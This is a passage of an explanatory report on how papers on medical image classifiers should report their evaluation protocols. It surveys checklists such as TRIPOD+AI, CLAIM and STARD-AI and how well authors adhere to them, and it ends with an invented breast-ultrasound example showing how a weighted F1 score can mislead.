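Hugging Face's own system, Community Evals, instead lets a benchmark's dataset page host a results table, to which anyone who has run an evaluation can submit a score. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) dates the system to 5 February. Benchmark makers describe the evaluation procedure in a file, and the system keeps a history of every change, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). This comes closer to a harness, because different people can follow the same written procedure. Community Evals covers fewer methods than the old site did, because the model must be public on Hugging Face and work with supported evaluation software, according to *Standardization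 of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

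## What a paper has to report

When a dataset has no shared evaluation harness, as with most private medical collections, readers know only the parts of the protocol that the paper describes. A complete description lets another group evaluate its own classifier under the same protocol, or see that its score and the paper's are not comparable.

| What the paper states | What readers cannot compare without it |
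|---|---|
| Dataset name and version | scores from releases with different images, labels or official splits |
| List of test images | a new classifier on the same images |
| Grouping rule (split by image, slide, patient or hospital) | a score on new patients with a score on new images of known patients |
| Tuning data and number of settings tried | a thoroughly tuned method with one left at its default settings |
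| Image preparation (size, cropping, colour) | two runs of the same network |
| Decision threshold or rule | precision, recall, F1 or accuracy of two classifiers |
| Metric formula | two scores called "macro F1" or "balanced accuracy" |
| Averaging over folds, images and patients | an F1 from pooled counts with a mean of fold scores |
| Number of runs, and which one the score comes from | the best of ten runs with an average |
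| Interval, and the unit it counts | a lead of one point with chance variation |
| Full confusion matrix | papers that print different metrics |
| Prediction for every test image | two classifiers in a paired test |

If a paper omits the formula for a score, readers can sometimes work it out from the other scores, but they cannot reconstruct a missing list of test images. A random seed is a poor substitute for the list, because the same seed can produce a different split if the file order or software changes.

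### A file of predictions

A file with one line per test image lets readers calculate AUROC, try another threshold, count by patient instead of by image, or resample the patients to get a confidence interval, none of which a confusion matrix allows. If someone later finds wrong labels or duplicate images in the test set, anyone can correct the old scores without rerunning the networks.

Each line of the prediction file needs the image's identifier in the dataset, a patient code, the true class, the classifier's output for every class, and the fold and training run if there were several. The file is small. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the predicted classes take up one or two megabytes, and all 1,000 outputs per image take up about 200.

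A reader cannot detect leakage from the file alone. If the researchers also publish the patient codes of the training images, the reader can check in seconds whether any code is in both lists.

### Copied and rerun baselines

For satellite-image models, Corley and colleagues ask researchers to mark every competitor's score in a results table as copied or rerun. A copied score should come with its source paper and protocol, and a rerun score with the settings of the new run. If the rerun result is far from the published one, researchers should report the difference instead of silently replacing the old number. Such a mark would have shown whether the 89.95% for AlexNet in the table of duodenal results came from the breast study or from a new experiment.

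A score copied from another paper can be valid, for example if both papers submitted predictions to the same hidden test set. If a paper reruns a method instead of copying its score, the settings it reports should include the number of tuning trials.

Corley and colleagues also want papers to report the mean and standard deviation of headline scores over at least three complete training runs. Each run should use different initial weights, image order and random image changes. If repeating the training requires too many resources, they accept a single run, provided the paper labels it as such and does not present a small gain as a clear improvement.

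They also propose releasing a network's weights under a named licence, or stating what prevents it, such as a sensor licence or rules on where data may be stored. Nearly a fifth of the papers in their audit published code but no weights, so users would have to retrain the network.

The last proposal is that a paper introducing both a new network and a new pretraining collection also report how an older network scores when pretrained on the new collection. Suppose the new network scores 92% with the new collection, and the older network scores 88% with an older one. If the older network reaches 91% with the new collection, three of the four points come from the data. Without that result, a reader would probably attribute the gain to the network's design.

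In the audit of satellite research, 94 of the 126 papers that named their pretraining data used a combination that no other paper in the audit used. Corley and colleagues therefore ask for at least one comparison with the pretraining data fixed to a public collection. They do not expect small laboratories to repeat the largest training runs, so the comparison can use a documented subset.

### Seven details and a fact sheet

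Vangala and colleagues derive their list of seven details from their experiments on children's chest radiographs:

- the evaluation split
- whether the pretrained weights were frozen or fine-tuned
- the decision threshold and how the researchers chose it
- a metric that exposes class imbalance
- how and where they fitted any calibration
- an interval or a paired comparison
- where practical, a check for differences between training and test images

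Calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Vangala and colleagues fitted this adjustment on their validation images. On the test images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it grew in 9 of 26 runs. Saying that a model was calibrated therefore means little unless the paper identifies the images used for fitting and for checking.

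The list is short enough to report alongside a score, but it omits the metric's formula, the averaging rule and the list of test images. A paper could therefore report all seven details and still leave readers unsure which version of macro F1 it used.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire of 27 mandatory and optional questions about a benchmark's purpose, data, procedure and reliability. It describes an evaluation protocol as running from preparing the inputs to combining the results, but its ImageNet example gives only three steps: the model receives an image, outputs a class prediction, and a program scores the prediction against the label. The example mentions top-5 accuracy only for human performance and gives no formula for scoring models. Such a sheet could introduce a benchmark to new users, but each paper would still have to describe how it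 produced its own score.

### The medical checklists

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for longer. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate a patient's present or future condition, whether or not they use images. Its checklist of 27 items, with 52 sub-items, replaces a 2015 version. It requires papers to report the reasons for any decision threshold, performance estimates with confidence intervals, and details of access to data, code and the model.

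The checklist item on data splits requires researchers to describe how they used the data and whether they partitioned it. Collins and colleagues state in their glossary that no participant should be in both the training and evaluation data. But the checklist covers reporting, not how to evaluate a model, so a paper that describes a random split by image could satisfy the item.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is more specific about images. Its current version has 44 items, including the scanner settings, how images were prepared and with which software versions, and the level at which the training and test sets are separate. Researchers should also state that level in the abstract, and should use established splits of public datasets to make comparison easier. They should compare their model with published ones, but that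 item does not specify whether to copy the old scores or rerun the old models.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older guideline for diagnostic tests. The 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include a table of the test's results against the reference diagnosis, which for a classifier is the confusion matrix. Researchers must also state whether they store the classifier's outputs and make them available for evaluation.

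The next table shows which details the five sets of rules name explicitly.

| Detail | Vangala and colleagues | Corley and colleagues | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping rule | the split in general | no separate item | the partition in general | yes | the development process in general |
| Threshold | yes | no separate item | yes | no separate item | yes |
| Metric | one that exposes imbalance | left to a shared harness | name and reasons | name and relevance | methods of estimation |
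| Uncertainty | interval or paired test | spread over runs | interval | interval or standard deviation | interval |
| Confusion matrix | no separate item | no separate item | no separate item | analysis of wrong cases | yes |
| Stored outputs | no separate item | no separate item | no separate item | no separate item | whether they are available |
| Copied or rerun | no separate item | yes | no separate item | no separate item | no separate item |

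All five deal with metrics, but none has an item that requires the written formula.

Other documents overlap with these rules. REFORMS is a list of 32 items for research that uses machine learning in any science. According to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, 19 researchers agreed on it after several rounds of revision. Metrics Reloaded, a 2024 guide to evaluating medical image analysis, mainly helps researchers choose suitable metrics before an experiment. Two groups that choose the same metric still have to report how they calculated it.

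The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022) have published a technical specification, TS 4213, on measuring classification performance. It could give papers a common set of definitions to cite, but readers have to buy it, and one shop lists the 33-page document at about €183. A paper that cites it should therefore still print the formula it uses. It should also name the edition, because ISO/IEC are working on a successor to the current one.

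### Whether authors follow the checklists

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) is the largest collection of evidence, combining earlier reviews that used the 2020 version of CLAIM. Across 421 studies, the median paper reported 68% of the applicable checklist items. At least half of the papers omitted measures of uncertainty or significance, and at least half omitted an analysis of misclassified cases.

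Papers published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 reported a larger share of the applicable checklist items than earlier papers, but the share did not rise with publication year after 2020. The before-and-after difference could also be due to stricter journals or a more experienced field, since there was no control group of journals.

The reviewers marked one item, the level at which the training and test sets are separate, as not applicable in at least half of the papers. This is puzzling, because every paper that divides its images does so at some level. A paper excused from this item can get a high compliance score even if its split leaks information between the training and test sets.

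Smaller reviews give similar averages. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* reports 71% for 34 imaging studies, and *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, which covers inflammation around dental implants, reports 73%. The first found that studies reported the details of data partitions inconsistently, and the second found few estimates of uncertainty. The results are more encouraging in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, where scores rose over time across 325 studies.

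These percentages are hard to compare. In *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, five assessors applied CLEAR, a checklist for studies that extract numerical features from scans, to the same paper. Their scores ranged from 45.7% to 82.2% for that paper and from 50.0% to 94.4% for a second one. A difference of a few points between two reviews is therefore weak evidence that one field reports better than another.

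Few authors mention a checklist. None of the studies in *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* reported following MI-CLAIM, a different checklist for clinical AI, although 17 were published after it. The studies still reported 72% of its items, so authors may describe much of their work without using a checklist.

These reviews count reported items, so they do not show whether scores have become more comparable. A paper can gain a point for naming its metric even if the name has two meanings. A direct test would be to take pairs of papers on the same dataset, from before and after a journal made a checklist compulsory, and count how often a reader could calculate the same metric on the same images for both.

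Indirect evidence suggests that poor reporting still limits comparison. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography*, which covers scans of the heart's arteries, excluded 41 of 76 deep-learning papers because they failed mandatory CLAIM criteria. The most common reason, in 31 papers, was poor documentation of the data source. *MRI deep learning models for assisted diagnosis of knee pathologies* attributes the difficulty of comparing its 54 studies to their varied methods and aims, with no checklist applied consistently.

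### Private images, page limits and cost

Hospitals often cannot publish their images, but they may be able to publish predictions under random patient codes. Other researchers could then recompute every score and confidence interval, though they could not test a new classifier on the same patients. A list linking codes to diagnoses is still patient information, so the hospital may have to approve its release, particularly for rare diseases. If the hospital refuses, the researchers can publish the confusion matrix and the counts per patient group. They can also run other groups' programs inside the hospital.

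Corley and colleagues accept private data and closed weights as long as the paper states the reason. Readers then know which comparison is impossible, but the stated reason does not replace it.

Page limits are a weaker obstacle, because both Collins and colleagues and Tejani and colleagues allow details in a supplement, and Collins and colleagues also accept a reference to a public study protocol. The abstract needs more care because readers often copy scores from it. Collins and colleagues' separate list for abstracts includes the performance estimates with confidence intervals. An abstract that also followed CLAIM's rule on the level of the split would have the two most useful qualifications next to the score.

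Most items in the first table take almost no extra work to report, since the researchers already have the image lists, settings and predictions. Repeated training is the main exception. Writing everything up also takes time, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. The number of competing checklists adds to the work. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* covers 16 publications, some of which update or extend others. A researcher with little time would do better to publish the prediction file and the image lists than to complete a second checklist.

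### Checklists filled in by rote

Authors usually complete a checklist by noting where each item appears in the paper. One preprint of a study that uses acoustic features includes a STARD-AI checklist. Nine entries are blank, including the intended sample size, the availability of data and code, and whether the classifier's outputs are stored. Readers cannot tell whether the authors considered these items irrelevant or overlooked them. The entry for the threshold refers to a paragraph in the methods, but does not show whether that paragraph gives a number.

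CLAIM now offers "yes", "no" and "not applicable" for each item, and Tejani and colleagues encourage authors to explain any "no" or "not applicable". *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)* recommends using "not applicable" only where an item allows it, and citing paragraph numbers instead of page numbers, which can change during publication. Corley and colleagues offer their own list, but advise reviewers to ask which missing check undermines the paper's claim instead of using the list as a pass-or-fail test.

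A file of predictions is harder to fill in by rote. A journal could also require a short program that reads the file and prints every score in the paper, which a reviewer could run in a minute. Running it would catch copying errors, wrong formulas and mislabelled averages. It would not show whether a team chose its settings on the test images, so the paper still has to describe how the settings were chosen.

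### One invented result, reported in two ways

Suppose a team trains a network to sort breast ultrasound examinations into normal, benign and malignant. A full specification could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | One of three classes per patient: normal, benign, malignant |
| Dataset | Hospital collection, version 1.2: 3,000 images of 1,000 patients; biopsy or two-year follow-up gives the label |
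| Test images | 612 images of 200 patients (100 normal, 60 benign, 40 malignant), in *test.csv* |
| Grouping | Each patient is in one set only; both hospitals contribute to every set |
| Training and tuning | 640 patients for training, 160 for tuning; 30 trials per method; no choices based on test patients |
| Starting weights | ImageNet; we fine-tuned all layers |
| Image preparation | We resized images to 224 × 224 pixels and scaled brightness with the training-set mean |
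| Decision rule | We averaged each class's probability over a patient's images; the highest average wins |
| Metrics | Accuracy: correct patients / 200. Averaged F1: unweighted mean of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) over the three classes |
| Runs | Seeds 1 to 5: 84.0%, 83.5%, 85.0%, 82.5%, 85.0%; mean 84.0%, standard deviation 1.1 points |
| Main result | Seed 1, which we fixed in advance: accuracy 84.0%, averaged F1 0.81 |
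| Interval | Accuracy 78.3% to 88.4% (95%, Wilson's formula, 200 patients) |
| Confusion matrix | True normal: 92, 6, 2. True benign: 6, 48, 6. True malignant: 4, 8, 28. Predictions in the same order |
| Baseline | ResNet-50, rerun on the same split with the same tuning: 81.0%; only our network right on 18 patients, only ResNet-50 on 12; exact McNemar p = 0.36 |
| Files | Predictions for all runs, patient codes for every set, code and weights; images are private |

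Papers usually report the same result as something like "Our network achieves an accuracy of 84.0% and an F1 of 0.84, outperforming ResNet-50 (81.0%)."

Every number in that sentence is correct, but the F1 of 0.84 is a class-weighted average. The averaged F1 from the same confusion matrix is 0.81. A reader who compared the 0.84 with another paper's averaged F1 of 0.82 would rank this network higher, although its averaged F1 is lower.

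"Outperforming" is also too strong, because a split of 18 to 12 could easily occur by chance. Readers can't tell from the single sentence that the network missed 12 of the 40 malignant cases.
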